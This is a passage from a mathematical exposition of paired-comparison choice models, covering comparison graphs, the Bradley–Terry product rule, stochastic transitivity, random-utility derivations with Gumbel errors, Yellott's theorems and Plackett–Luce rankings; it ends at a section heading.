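Few investigators collect data on every pair. In a *comparison graph*, the options are points and a line joins each pair that the investigator compared. Suppose the lines join a to b, b to d, d to c and c to a, forming a square without diagonals. This graph contains no triangle, so the product rule for triples does not apply. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm include this design among their examples because the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula still restricts the data. Strengths cancel around a square as they do around a triangle,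 so the odds of a over b, b over d, d over c and c over a must multiply to one.

Suppose the odds of a over b, b over d and a over c are all 2 to 1. The chain through b makes a four times as strong as d. The chain through c gives the same answer only if the odds of c over d are also 2 to 1. If they are 1 to 2 instead, the chain through c makes a and d equally strong, and no set of strengths fits all four odds.

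If the investigator had also compared a with d, the new line would have cut the square into two triangles, and the equations for the triangles would together imply the equation for the square. When the data cover every pair, there is always a diagonal to cut a longer cycle into shorter ones, so checking triples is enough.

For any comparison graph, the number of independent restrictions is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of options, plus the number of *connected parts*. A connected part is a group of options linked to one another by chains of comparisons, with no comparisons to options outside the group. The square has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 restriction. To find a sufficient list of cycles to check, Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues add any cycle to the list, delete one of its lines from the graph, and repeat until no cycles remain.

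They took the count from the literature on Harsanyi's problem of whether one shared set of prior probabilities could account for several sets of beliefs, each expressed as conditional probabilities. The mathematics is nearly identical. Strengths correspond to the shared prior, and the choice probabilities in each choice set correspond to beliefs conditional on one event.

### The General Product Rule

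Cycles can also pass through choice sets with more than two options. Take options a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and suppose the data include a choice set S₁ that contains a₁ and a₂, a set S₂ that contains a₂ and a₃, and so on, up to a set Sₙ that contains aₙ and a₁. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's *General Product Rule* requires that, for every such cycle,

p(a₁; S₁) × p(a₂; S₂) × … × p(aₙ; Sₙ) = p(a₂; S₁) × p(a₃; S₂) × … × p(a₁; Sₙ).

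The left side multiplies the probabilities of choosing the earlier option at each step, and the right side multiplies the probabilities of choosing the later one. For a cycle of three pairs, the General Product Rule reduces to the product rule. When two choice sets S and T both contain a and b, going from a to b in S and back in T gives p(a; S) × p(b; T) = p(b; S) × p(a; T), which is IIA.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that data from any collection of choice sets fit the Luce rule exactly when they satisfy this condition. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues made the same observation independently. The Luce rule implies the condition, again by cancellation, because both sides of the equation have the same total strengths in the denominator and the same individual strengths, in a different order, in the numerator.

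In the other direction, we set one option's strength to 1. To find the strength v(a) of any other option a, we follow a chain of overlapping choice sets from a to the fixed option, multiplying at each step by the current option's choice probability divided by the next option's. All chains from a give the same strength, because going out along one and back along another makes a cycle, and by the General Product Rule, the ratios around a cycle multiply to 1. If a and b belong to the same choice set S, adding a step from b to a at the start of a's chain gives a chain for b, so v(b)/v(a) = p(b; S)/p(a; S). The probabilities within S are therefore proportional to the strengths, and since they sum to 1, they follow the Luce rule.

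The theorem holds even when some choice probabilities are zero. The cycles then use only options that the person sometimes chooses from the set in question, and the Luce rule applies only to those options. A set from which the person always picks the same option cannot form a step in a cycle, so, like a set left out of the study, it does not restrict the strengths.

The previous section described data from {a,b,c}, {a,d}, {b,d} and {c,d}, to which the choice axiom does not apply. The product rule for triples does not apply either, because the three pairs form no triangle. The General Product Rule does apply, through cycles such as the one from a to b within {a,b,c}, from b to d, and from d back to a. The data contain five free probabilities, two from {a,b,c} and one from each pair, while the strengths have three free values, so there are two independent restrictions.

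Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that IIA alone guarantees that strengths exist if every choice probability is positive and every choice set contains the same default option, such as buying nothing. This holds whichever sets the data cover. If the data include every pair as well as some larger sets, IIA and the product rule together are enough.

### Which designs can contradict the model

An investigator needs comparisons that form cycles to test whether the Bradley–Terry formula is true, but can compare strengths using comparisons that connect the options. The table shows the difference for six options.

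| Design | Compared pairs | Connected parts | Independent restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Star: one option against each of the others | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring: each option against two neighbours | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate triangles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All pairs | 15 | 1 | 10 |

The star is an example of a *tree*, a connected graph without cycles. On a tree, any positive choice probabilities fit the formula perfectly. The strengths can be found by giving one option strength 1 and working outwards. Each comparison then sets the strength of one new option, so no comparison can conflict with the strengths already set. A perfect fit to a star is therefore no evidence for the model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that such designs are common in experimental economics and psychology. Clithero's 2018 study, for example, collected choice frequencies only for a star, though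 testing the formula was not its purpose. A 2015 study by Davis-Stober and colleagues started from a star but added comparisons that closed cycles.

In a star, comparing any two outer options closes a triangle. In general, though, new comparisons may leave the old ones untested. Suppose an investigator has compared c with a and with b, and now adds all three comparisons among c, d and e. The new triangle could violate the product rule, but the comparisons of c with a and b still belong to no cycle, so the new data cannot contradict them.

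Pooling two studies may reveal a violation of the model that neither could reveal alone. One laboratory might compare a with b and a with c, and another might compare d with b and d with c. Each set of comparisons forms a tree, so each laboratory will find strengths that fit its data. The pooled comparisons form the cycle a–b–d–c–a, and the two sets of strengths may be incompatible. The pooled test makes sense only if both laboratories sampled the same population, because otherwise a failure might reflect differences between the people rather than a flaw in the formula.

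Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also describe a design that tests seven options with only nine comparisons. It compares one central option with each of the other six, then splits those six into three pairs and compares the members of each pair. The comparisons form three triangles that share the central option. Dropping any comparison would leave the other two in its triangle untested. A ring of seven options needs only seven comparisons, but it has a single restriction, so a doubling of the odds in one comparison could cancel a halving in another. With three triangles, errors can cancel only within the same triangle.

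We can compare the strengths of two options only if a chain of comparisons connects them. As the previous section showed, unconnected options share no common multiplier, so even if two separate triangles pass every available test, we can't tell whether the options in one are stronger than those in the other. The same applies to separate pairs, such as those from a set of prompts with one comparison of two answers each.

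The odds of a over b and of c over d cannot predict a choice between a and c unless another comparison, such as b with d, links the two pairs. If a beats b, b beats d and c beats d, each with odds of 2 to 1, then a is four times as strong as d and c is twice as strong as d, so a should beat c two times in three. These three comparisons form a tree, with no cycle to test, so the investigator can check the prediction only by offering people a choice between a and c.

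## How much more the product rule demands than strong stochastic transitivity

If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, the product rule fixes the exact value of p(a,c), whereas strong stochastic transitivity only requires p(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two. Probabilities that obey the product rule always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under the product rule, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Both of these odds are at least 1, so their product is at least as large as either. Since higher odds mean a higher probability, p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c).

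If the odds of a over b and of b over c both exceed 1, their product exceeds each of them, so the product rule requires p(a,c) to be strictly larger than both p(a,b) and p(b,c). We can call this requirement the *strict form*. Si includes it in the definition of strong transitivity, as do He and Natenzon, while Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, treats it as a separate condition.

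Strong stochastic transitivity does not imply the product rule, as the earlier example with all three probabilities at 2/3 showed. When p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 2/3, strong transitivity allows any p(a,c) of at least 2/3, and its strict form allows any value above 2/3, but the product rule requires p(a,c) to be 4/5.

Strong stochastic transitivity constrains the order of the choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, show that it is equivalent to a simpler condition: if a is chosen over b at least half the time, so that p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c) for every third option c. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* describes the same condition as a pattern in the table of choice probabilities. When the options are listed from strongest to weakest, the probabilities never fall along a row and never rise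 down a column.

Strong stochastic transitivity still holds after any distortion that keeps the probabilities in order and treats both options in a pair alike. The product rule may not. In the running example, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, halving every probability's distance from 1/2 changes the two probabilities of 2/3 to 7/12 and the 4/5 to 13/20. Strong transitivity still holds, but the product rule fails, because the odds of a over b and of b over c are both 1.4, and their product is 1.96, while the odds of a over c are about 1.86. The only distortions of this kind that always preserve the product rule are those that multiply every log-odds by the same positive number.

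### Models built on score differences

Between the two conditions lie the models in which only the difference between two scores matters:

p(a,b) = F(s(a) − s(b)),

where F is an increasing curve with F(x) + F(−x) = 1. Economists call these models *Fechnerian*, after Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, and statisticians call them *linear models*. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone's equal-variance model, in which the impressions of all options fluctuate independently and equally widely, uses the cumulative normal curve. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes Thurstone's models and Bradley–Terry as the most commonly applied in the field.

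Every such model satisfies the strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. The earlier argument for Bradley–Terry required only that a wider gap between scores mean a higher probability, which is true of any increasing F.

Once we have chosen F, p(a,b) and p(b,c) determine p(a,c). We convert each probability into a score gap, add the gaps, and convert the sum back into a probability. Latta (1979), in *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, calls such a recipe a *composition rule*. For the logistic curve, it amounts to multiplying odds:

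p(a,c) = p(a,b)p(b,c) / [p(a,b)p(b,c) + p(b,a)p(c,b)].

For the normal curve, usually written Φ, the rule is

p(a,c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(a,b)) + Φ⁻¹(p(b,c))),

which has no such simplification.

Suppose a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives odds of 16 to 1 for a over c, a probability of 16/17, or about 94.1%. In the normal model, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 0.842. Two such gaps add up to about 1.683, which gives a probability of about 95.4%, or odds of about 20.7 to 1. The normal model therefore violates the product rule.

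With 90% in place of 80%, Bradley–Terry gives 81/82, or about 98.8%, and the normal model gives about 99.5%. The gap between the two percentages is smaller than before, but the relative difference in how often c wins is larger, with c winning once in 82 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 193 under the normal model.

The table compares these predictions with the limit that strong transitivity sets. It also includes a third score-difference model, based on the Cauchy curve F(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the other two curves.

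| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | Strong transitivity | Cauchy | Bradley–Terry | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | at least 66.7% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| 80% | at least 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| 90% | at least 90% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The order of the last three columns illustrates a general result. Latta ranks models by how extreme their composition rules are, meaning how far they put p(a,c) from 1/2 for given values of p(a,b) and p(b,c). Models whose curves have short tails tend to be more extreme than those whose curves have long tails. For large x, the normal curve's gap below 1 shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), while the logistic curve's shrinks only like exp(−x). Latta proves that the normal model is more extreme than Bradley–Terry.

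Latta also proves that any composition rule obeying certain basic axioms comes from some score-difference model. So an analyst who assumes that p(a,b) and p(b,c) determine p(a,c) through such a rule has in effect assumed a score-difference model. The product rule is stricter because it also specifies which curve converts score differences into probabilities.

For moderate probabilities, the choice of curve makes little practical difference. Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that the two models make almost the same predictions for pairs, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Even if we knew that p(a,b) and p(b,c) were exactly 80%, we would need about 2,500 comparisons of a with c to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the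 product rule's 94.1% from Thurstone's 95.4% at the 5% significance level. Data that fit Bradley–Terry well are therefore better evidence that choice probabilities depend on score differences than that they follow the product rule in particular.

The curve matters more when we predict a comparison that nobody has made. Suppose we know only how often a and b each beat a third option c. If a beats c more often than b does, every score-difference model makes a the favourite against b, but we cannot say how often a should win unless we know the curve. *Time will tell* (2018) proves that, under the score-difference assumption, data on how long people take to choose yield an exact probability that a beats b. The product rule gives an exact probability without response times because it assumes the logistic curve.

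### The quadruple condition

How could an investigator test for score differences without assuming a particular curve? The usual condition compares four options at a time. The *quadruple condition* requires that

if p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).

In a score-difference model, the first inequality means that s(a) − s(b) ≥ s(c) − s(d). Rearranging gives s(a) − s(c) ≥ s(b) − s(d), so the second inequality holds. The condition also applies when some of the four options are the same. Setting d = c and taking p(c,c) to be 1/2 gives Davidson and Marschak's version of strong transitivity: if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c).

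The product rule is similar to the quadruple condition but stronger. Under the product rule, log-odds are differences between scores, so the log-odds of a over b minus those of c over d must equal the log-odds of a over c minus those of b over d. The quadruple condition requires only that these two quantities have the same sign. It depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, so it still holds under the order-preserving distortions that break the product rule, and the normal model satisfies it.

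Strong transitivity does not imply the quadruple condition. Ryan gives an example in which each option has a number between 0 and 1, and the favourite's probability of winning is

1/2 + 1/2 × (favourite's number)² × (favourite's lead).

Strong transitivity holds because the probability of choosing an option rises with its own number and falls with its rival's. But a given lead raises that probability more between two strong options than between two weak ones. If a, b, c and d have the numbers 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, then a beats b and c beats d with the same probability, 9/16, even though c's lead over d is four times a's lead over b. The quadruple condition then requires p(a,c) and p(b,d) to be equal, but p(a,c) is 0.75 and p(b,d) is about 0.83. Therefore no score-difference model with an increasing curve fits.

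Davidson and Marschak state that for three options, strong transitivity is sufficient for suitable scores to exist. This is true of the strict form, because we can always draw an increasing curve through the three probabilities. The ordinary form can fail when probabilities are equal. If p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all 2/3, the score gaps must all be equal. But the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, so all three gaps would have to be zero, which gives a probability of 1/2, not 2/3. To fit these probabilities, the curve would need a flat stretch, which Ryan allows in a separate, weaker class of models.

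For large and finely graded sets of options, the quadruple condition is sufficient as well as necessary. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report the theorem, it needs two further assumptions. The first is that if one option beats a with probability at least q and another beats a with probability at most q, then some option beats a with probability exactly q. The second is that p(a,c) depends continuously on p(a,b) and p(b,c). These assumptions nearly hold for sums of money but not for a handful of wines.

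For a small set, the quadruple condition can hold even though no scores exist. Suppose five options have these probabilities:

| | against b | against c | against d | against e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| b | – | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| c | – | – | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| d | – | – | – | 0.63 |

The gap between a and b must be wider than the gap between d and e, since 0.64 exceeds 0.63. Similarly, the gap between b and c must be wider than the gap between c and d. Adding the two comparisons makes the gap between a and c wider than the gap between c and e, yet p(a,c) is 0.71 and p(c,e) is 0.72. The quadruple condition does not rule out these probabilities because each application starts from a single comparison of two probabilities, and the contradiction appears only when we add two comparisons.

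When the number of options is known and finite, Davidson and Marschak propose writing down all the inequalities between score gaps that the probabilities imply and checking whether any scores satisfy them. When the number is unknown and possibly finite, they knew of no adequate set of axioms, and they cite a conjecture by Scott and Suppes that none exists under certain natural restrictions on the axioms' form. The product rule, by contrast, can be checked using only triples of options when the data cover every pair.

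The two conditions also produce different scales. Under Debreu's assumptions, the scores form an interval scale, so their unit is arbitrary, whereas the product rule fixes the unit. Even without knowing the curve, we can tell that c's score lies halfway between those of a and b if a beats c as often as c beats b.

Choices made with certainty are also a problem for score differences. Davidson and Marschak point out that if someone always takes six cents over five and always takes a large sum over nothing, both choices have probability 1. The two gaps in value would then have to be equal, which is absurd.

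### The ladder of conditions

Under positivity, and for a finite set of options, the conditions form a ladder in which each one implies those before it. Each also corresponds to a form that the choice probabilities can take:

- *Weak transitivity*: each option has a value, and the option with the higher value wins at least half the time. The values say nothing about how often it wins.
- *Moderate transitivity*: p(a,b) is an increasing function of the difference in value divided by a distance between the two options. He and Natenzon proved that this form is equivalent to their slightly stricter version of the condition, as *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes.
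- *Strong transitivity, in its strict form*: p(a,b) rises with a's score and falls with b's. Ryan credits Tversky and Russo with proving the equivalence in 1969.
- *Score differences*: p(a,b) depends only on the gap between the scores, through some increasing curve.
- *The product rule*: that curve is the logistic curve, once the scores are in suitable units.

The distance in the moderate form can make similar options easier to compare. This lets the model account for the snack experiment described earlier, in which KitKat beat M&M's far more often than it beat fruit snacks. With a logistic curve, values of 1 for KitKat, 0.7 for M&M's and 0 for fruit snacks reproduce all three proportions if the distance is 0.18 between the two chocolates, 2.17 between M&M's and fruit snacks, and 2.24 between KitKat and fruit snacks. People choose between the chocolates quite consistently because the distance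 between them is small, even though their values are close.

Four options are enough to separate all five conditions. In every row of the table below, p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d) are 0.6, and only the other three probabilities change.

| Strictest condition satisfied | p(a,c) | p(b,d) | p(a,d) | Why the next condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | p(a,d) is below both p(a,b) and p(b,d) |
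| Moderate transitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | p(a,d) is below p(b,d) |
| Strong transitivity | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | p(a,b) = p(c,d), but p(a,c) is below p(b,d) |
| Score differences | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | the odds of a over c are 2.33 instead of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| Product rule | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 27/35 ≈ 0.77 | – |

The probabilities in the fourth row fit scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 if each extra point of lead adds 0.1 to the probability of winning. Each probability in that row is within 0.03 of the one below it.

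## What noise in judgement produces the model, and why pairs cannot settle larger choices

A score-difference model needs a curve that turns a lead in score into a probability. Such a curve could come from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. If a person chooses whichever option makes the strongest impression at that moment, the shape of the curve depends on how the impressions fluctuate.

### A fixed score plus a random error

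In a *random utility model*, each option a has a total

U(a) = s(a) + X(a),

where s(a) is its fixed score and X(a) is a random error that takes a new value on every occasion. The person chooses the option with the largest total. The error can be fluctuation within a person or something that the person knows and the analyst doesn't. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, give the example of a customer who rates five pairs of running shoes by brand and price, then tries them on. The rating is the fixed part and the fit is the error. The customer may have no doubt about which pair to buy, but the choice looks random to an analyst who cannot feel the shoes.

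The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are independent and all have the *double exponential* distribution, also called the *Gumbel* distribution. The probability that such an error is at most x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

The distribution is lopsided. An error above 3 has a probability of about 5%, but an error below −3 has a probability of about two in a billion.

The derivation is easier in terms of waiting times. Let Y be a random waiting time that exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Then −ln Y has the double exponential distribution, because −ln Y is at most x exactly when Y is at least exp(−x). Since s(a) = ln v(a), we can write option a's total as −ln(Y(a)/v(a)), so the option with the largest total is the one with the smallest Y(a)/v(a). The choice is therefore a race between alarm clocks. Option a's clock rings after a time Y(a)/v(a), and as long as it is silent, it is liable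 to ring at a constant rate v(a). Both a's and b's clocks are still silent at time t with probability exp(−(v(a) + v(b))t), so the probability that a's clock rings first is

p(a,b) = ∫₀^∞ v(a) exp(−(v(a) + v(b))t) dt = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)).

With more than two clocks, the exponent contains the sum of all their strengths, and the same integral gives the Luce rule. In a pair, a wins when X(b) − X(a) is less than s(a) − s(b), so the calculation also shows that the difference between two double exponential errors follows the logistic curve.

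Yellott recounts how this result emerged. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that independent, identically distributed errors reproduce the Bradley–Terry model exactly when their differences are logistic. In 1959, Luce asked which errors have logistic differences, and whether any of them also produce choice probabilities that satisfy his axiom for larger choice sets. Holman and Marley found that double exponential errors do both, and Luce and Suppes reported their proof in 1965.

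Hamilton and colleagues describe Thompson and Singh's 1967 argument for why errors might have this distribution. Suppose that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches the double exponential for many common kinds of stimuli, including normally distributed ones. The argument gives the double exponential a psychological meaning, but pair choices alone could hardly confirm it because the two models' predictions are so similar.

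### Two rules that agree on every pair

Reversing the sign of every error makes the long tail point downwards but leaves the distribution of the difference between two errors unchanged, because the logistic curve is symmetric. The reversed errors therefore give exactly the same Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs, but different probabilities for choices among three options.

We can see this by replacing the alarm clocks with light bulbs. The life of option a's bulb is again exponentially distributed, with mean v(a), and the person chooses the option whose bulb lasts longest. This is the random utility model with reversed errors, since the logarithm of the life of a's bulb is ln v(a) plus a reversed double exponential error. The table compares the two rules for the running example, with strengths 4, 2 and 1.

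| Rule | a over b | b over c | a over c | a from all three | b from all three | c from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clock to ring | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 60/105 | 30/105 | 15/105 |
| Longest-lasting bulb | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 64/105 | 30/105 | 11/105 |

The figure of 64/105 comes from an identity in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023). The probability that a outlasts both rivals is 1 minus the probability that b outlasts a, minus the probability that c outlasts a, plus the probability that both outlast a, because the two subtractions count that case twice. Both outlast a when a burns out first, which has probability 1/7, so the result is 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 64/105.

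Under the bulb rule, the odds of choosing a over c are 4 to 1 when they are the only options, but 64 to 11, or about 5.8 to 1, when b is also an option. The rule therefore violates the choice axiom, even though its pair probabilities satisfy the product rule.

The two rules can differ more when there are more options. Carson and colleagues give their five pairs of shoes scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. With double exponential errors, 43.7% of customers buy the best-rated pair and 7.6% buy the worst-rated. With reversed errors, the figures are 52.7% and 3.2%. Carson and colleagues suggest thinking of customers with double exponential errors as looking for a reason to accept a pair, and those with reversed errors as looking for a reason to reject one. They fitted both models to six standard data sets, and the model with reversed errors fitted better in all six.

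Pair probabilities constrain larger choices even less if we drop the assumption of independent errors. If we assume only that people choose according to a ranking, which may vary between people or occasions, the pair probabilities in the table allow the probability of choosing a from all three options to be anything from 7/15 to 2/3 (about 47% to 67%). Without rankings, there is no limit. Someone could follow the Bradley–Terry formula for every pair of wines and still always pick the middle-priced bottle from three. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit to pairs therefore does not establish the choice axiom for three or more options.

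### What Yellott proved

In 1977, Yellott studied how much choices reveal about the errors in random utility models. His theorems assume that the errors are independent and identically distributed, and that p(a,b) is a continuous, strictly increasing function of a's lead in score. Two such models make the same predictions for pairs if and only if the difference between two errors has the same distribution in both models, apart from a change of unit.

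Errors other than the double exponential and its reverse can also have logistic differences. In 1964 the mathematician R. G. Laha constructed another distribution with this property, unrelated to either of them. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott doubted that anybody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Thurstone's normal model doesn't have this ambiguity, because if the difference between two independent errors is normal, the errors must be normal too. Harald Cramér proved this in 1936, nine years after Thurstone had taken it for granted.

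Yellott's result is much stronger for pairs and triples together. Within his class of models, choices from three options and all their pairs satisfy the choice axiom for every set of scores if and only if the errors are double exponential, up to a shift and a change of unit. The bulb rule and Laha's distribution therefore both violate the axiom once triples are included.

Choices from three options provide more information than pairs because two comparisons in the same choice share an error. Mathematicians can describe a distribution as a combination of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The distribution of the difference between two errors determines the amplitudes but not the phases. In a choice from a, b and c, option a wins if X(b) − X(a) and X(c) − X(a) are both small enough, and X(a) appears in both differences. Their joint distribution also determines the phases, apart from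 a shift, as long as no amplitude is zero. The double exponential distribution meets this condition.

Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking*, reports that for any number n, there are different error distributions that no experiment with n or fewer options can tell apart. This disproves Yellott's conjecture that three options could distinguish any two types of error distribution, but it does not affect the result for the double exponential.

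Yellott's theorem also requires the errors to be independent. If a good mood raises every total by the same amount, the choices do not change, so no choice experiment can detect the mood. De Palma and Kilani describe a less trivial case, dating back to Strauss in 1979, where correlated double exponential errors also produce the Luce rule. Choices that obey the axiom are therefore compatible with several accounts of the mental process behind them.

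Correlated errors are a problem for pair data in the normal model too. The probability p(a,b) depends only on the gap between the two scores divided by the spread of the difference between their errors, so a small gap with strongly correlated errors can give the same probability as a wide gap with independent ones. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, and argues for asking people to choose the best of three instead.

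A model can also fit data from pairs well but make implausible predictions for triples. In a model of animal behaviour that Dawkins proposed in 1969, each option has a threshold, and better options have lower ones. The animal's excitation takes a random level, and the animal picks at random among the options whose thresholds are below that level. If there are none, the process starts again. Yellott notes that this model fits a great deal of pair data very well, as do Thurstone's model and the choice axiom. With three options, however, the probability of choosing the worst in the model is exactly two thirds of the probability of choosing it over the best in a pair, whether the middle option is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Yellott thought this prediction much too strong to be generally true.

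### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott asked whether a weaker assumption than the choice axiom could lead to the double exponential distribution. He imagined asking someone to choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then to choose one from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. He called this condition *invariance under uniform expansion of the choice set*.

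The choice axiom implies this condition, because offering k servings of each drink multiplies every drink's total strength by k and leaves its share unchanged. The converse does not hold in general, but Yellott proved that it holds within his class of random utility models.

The proof uses the best serving of each drink. With k cups of coffee, the largest coffee total is coffee's score plus the largest of k errors. The probability that all k errors are at most x is F(x)^k. For the double exponential distribution this equals F(x − ln k), so the largest error has the same distribution as a single error shifted up by ln k. The shift is the same for coffee, tea and milk, so the choice probabilities do not change. Yellott showed that no other distribution has this property for every k.

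With the reversed errors, extra servings of both drinks make the better one more likely to be chosen. Suppose coffee and tea are the only options and coffee has twice the strength of tea. One coffee bulb outlasts one tea bulb with probability 2/3, but with two bulbs of each kind, the longest-lasting is a coffee bulb with probability 11/15. If the errors have an upper limit, the probability of choosing the better drink approaches 1 as k, the number of servings of each drink, increases, because each drink almost certainly has a serving whose error is close to the limit.

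The argument requires every identical cup to have its own independent error. If someone cannot tell the cups apart, it seems more natural to give them all the same error. The number of servings then makes no difference under any distribution, so the double exponential is no longer the only one that meets the condition. If the three drinks have equal strengths in the model and only a second, identical cup of coffee is added, the Luce rule raises coffee's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, which is close to Debreu's objection.

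### From choices to rankings

Suppose a person ranks a set of options by choosing the best, then the best of those left, and so on. If each choice is independent and follows the Luce rule with the same strengths, the probability of the ranking a, b, c is

v(a)/(v(a) + v(b) + v(c)) × v(b)/(v(b) + v(c)).

This is the *Plackett–Luce model*. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) treats it as one case of a general method that turns any choice model into a ranking model by repeated selection.

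The person could instead form one impression of each option and sort the options. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) describes this version, in which each option has a single total with a double exponential error and the ranking lists the totals from largest to smallest. The ranking probabilities are the same. In the race between alarm clocks, the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. After the first clock rings, the others keep the same ringing rates, so the race for second place is like a new race without the winner.

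*Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) states that removing options from a Plackett–Luce ranking leaves another Plackett–Luce ranking, in which the remaining options keep their strengths. An analyst with a ranking of three wines therefore doesn't need to know whether the person ranked only those three or ranked ten, seven of which are missing from the data.

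In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) start from rankings and derive the choice axiom. Their main axiom is that, when the options are split into two groups, the order within one group is independent of the event that the whole other group comes first in some particular order. This implies the Plackett–Luce model. The choice axiom follows if the person also chooses from any smaller set by picking whichever of its options is highest in their ranking of the full set.

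A ranking contains more information than a choice, and rankings can distinguish some random utility models that choices cannot. But Yellott proved in 1980 that if choices from n options and their subsets cannot distinguish two models that add errors to fixed scores, rankings of the n options cannot either. This holds even if the errors are correlated.

### Ranking from the worst upwards

People can also be asked to pick the worst option first. If the same strengths apply to both tasks, the probability of picking b as the worse of a and b should equal the probability of picking a as the better. The strengths for choosing the worst must then be the reciprocals of the original ones. If a, b and c have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the reciprocals are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so c is picked as the worst of the three with probability 4/7, b with probability 2/7 and a with probability 1/7.

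Under best-first ranking, the order a, c, b has probability 4/7 × 1/3 = 4/21, because a must be chosen as the best of the three, and then c as the better of b and c. Under worst-first ranking, the same order has probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 8/35, because b must be chosen as the worst of the three, and then c as the worse of a and c. The table gives the expected numbers in 105 rankings of each kind.

| Order, best to worst | Best first | Worst first |
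|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40 | 40 |
| a, c, b | 20 | 24 |
| b, a, c | 24 | 20 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 10 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 6 |
| c, b, a | 5 | 5 |

The worst-first rankings put a at the top 64 times, b 30 times and c 11 times, the same proportions as under the light-bulb rule. Ranking from the worst upwards is like listing the bulbs in the order they burn out.

The two procedures agree on an order exactly when the square of the middle option's strength equals the product of the other two strengths. Here the order a, b, c and its reverse meet this condition, because 2² = 4 × 1. The procedures agree on all six orders only if every option meets the condition when it is in the middle, which requires all three strengths to be equal. Luce proved in 1959 that his axiom conflicts with reversible ranking in this way, and Block and Marschak extended the result a year later.

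De Palma and Kilani show that the conflict does not depend on people ranking in independent stages. They assume only that best and worst choices come from the same random ranking. If both kinds of choice obey a Luce rule, every option in a set must be equally likely to be chosen.

Yellott found by computer search that, for three options, the probability of any given order never differs by more than 0.05 between the two procedures. He concluded that the difference would be practically impossible to detect, but this is too pessimistic for large data sets. In the example above, about 500 rankings from each procedure would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

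Yellott traced the conflict to the lopsided shape of the double exponential distribution. Choosing the smallest total is the same as choosing the largest after reversing the sign of every score and error, and a reversed double exponential is no longer double exponential. Normal errors are symmetric, so Thurstone's model gives the same ranking probabilities in both directions, but it violates the choice axiom. He also pointed out that people might reverse only the scores and keep the double exponential errors. Best and worst choices would then both obey the axiom, but they would no longer come from the same totals, and the two ranking procedures would still disagree.

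Analysts who use the Plackett–Luce model must therefore decide in which direction people rank. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) includes a reverse Plackett–Luce model, which builds the list by eliminating the worst option first. *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018) lets the ranker fill either the highest or the lowest vacant place at each stage, and estimates the order in which the places are filled from the data.

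## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when the product rule fails

Maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used, produces strengths for almost any set of comparisons, including many that no strengths can reproduce. An analyst who looks only at the fitted strengths will not notice when the product rule fails. The meaning of the strengths then depends on which features of the data the fit uses.

### Matching the win totals

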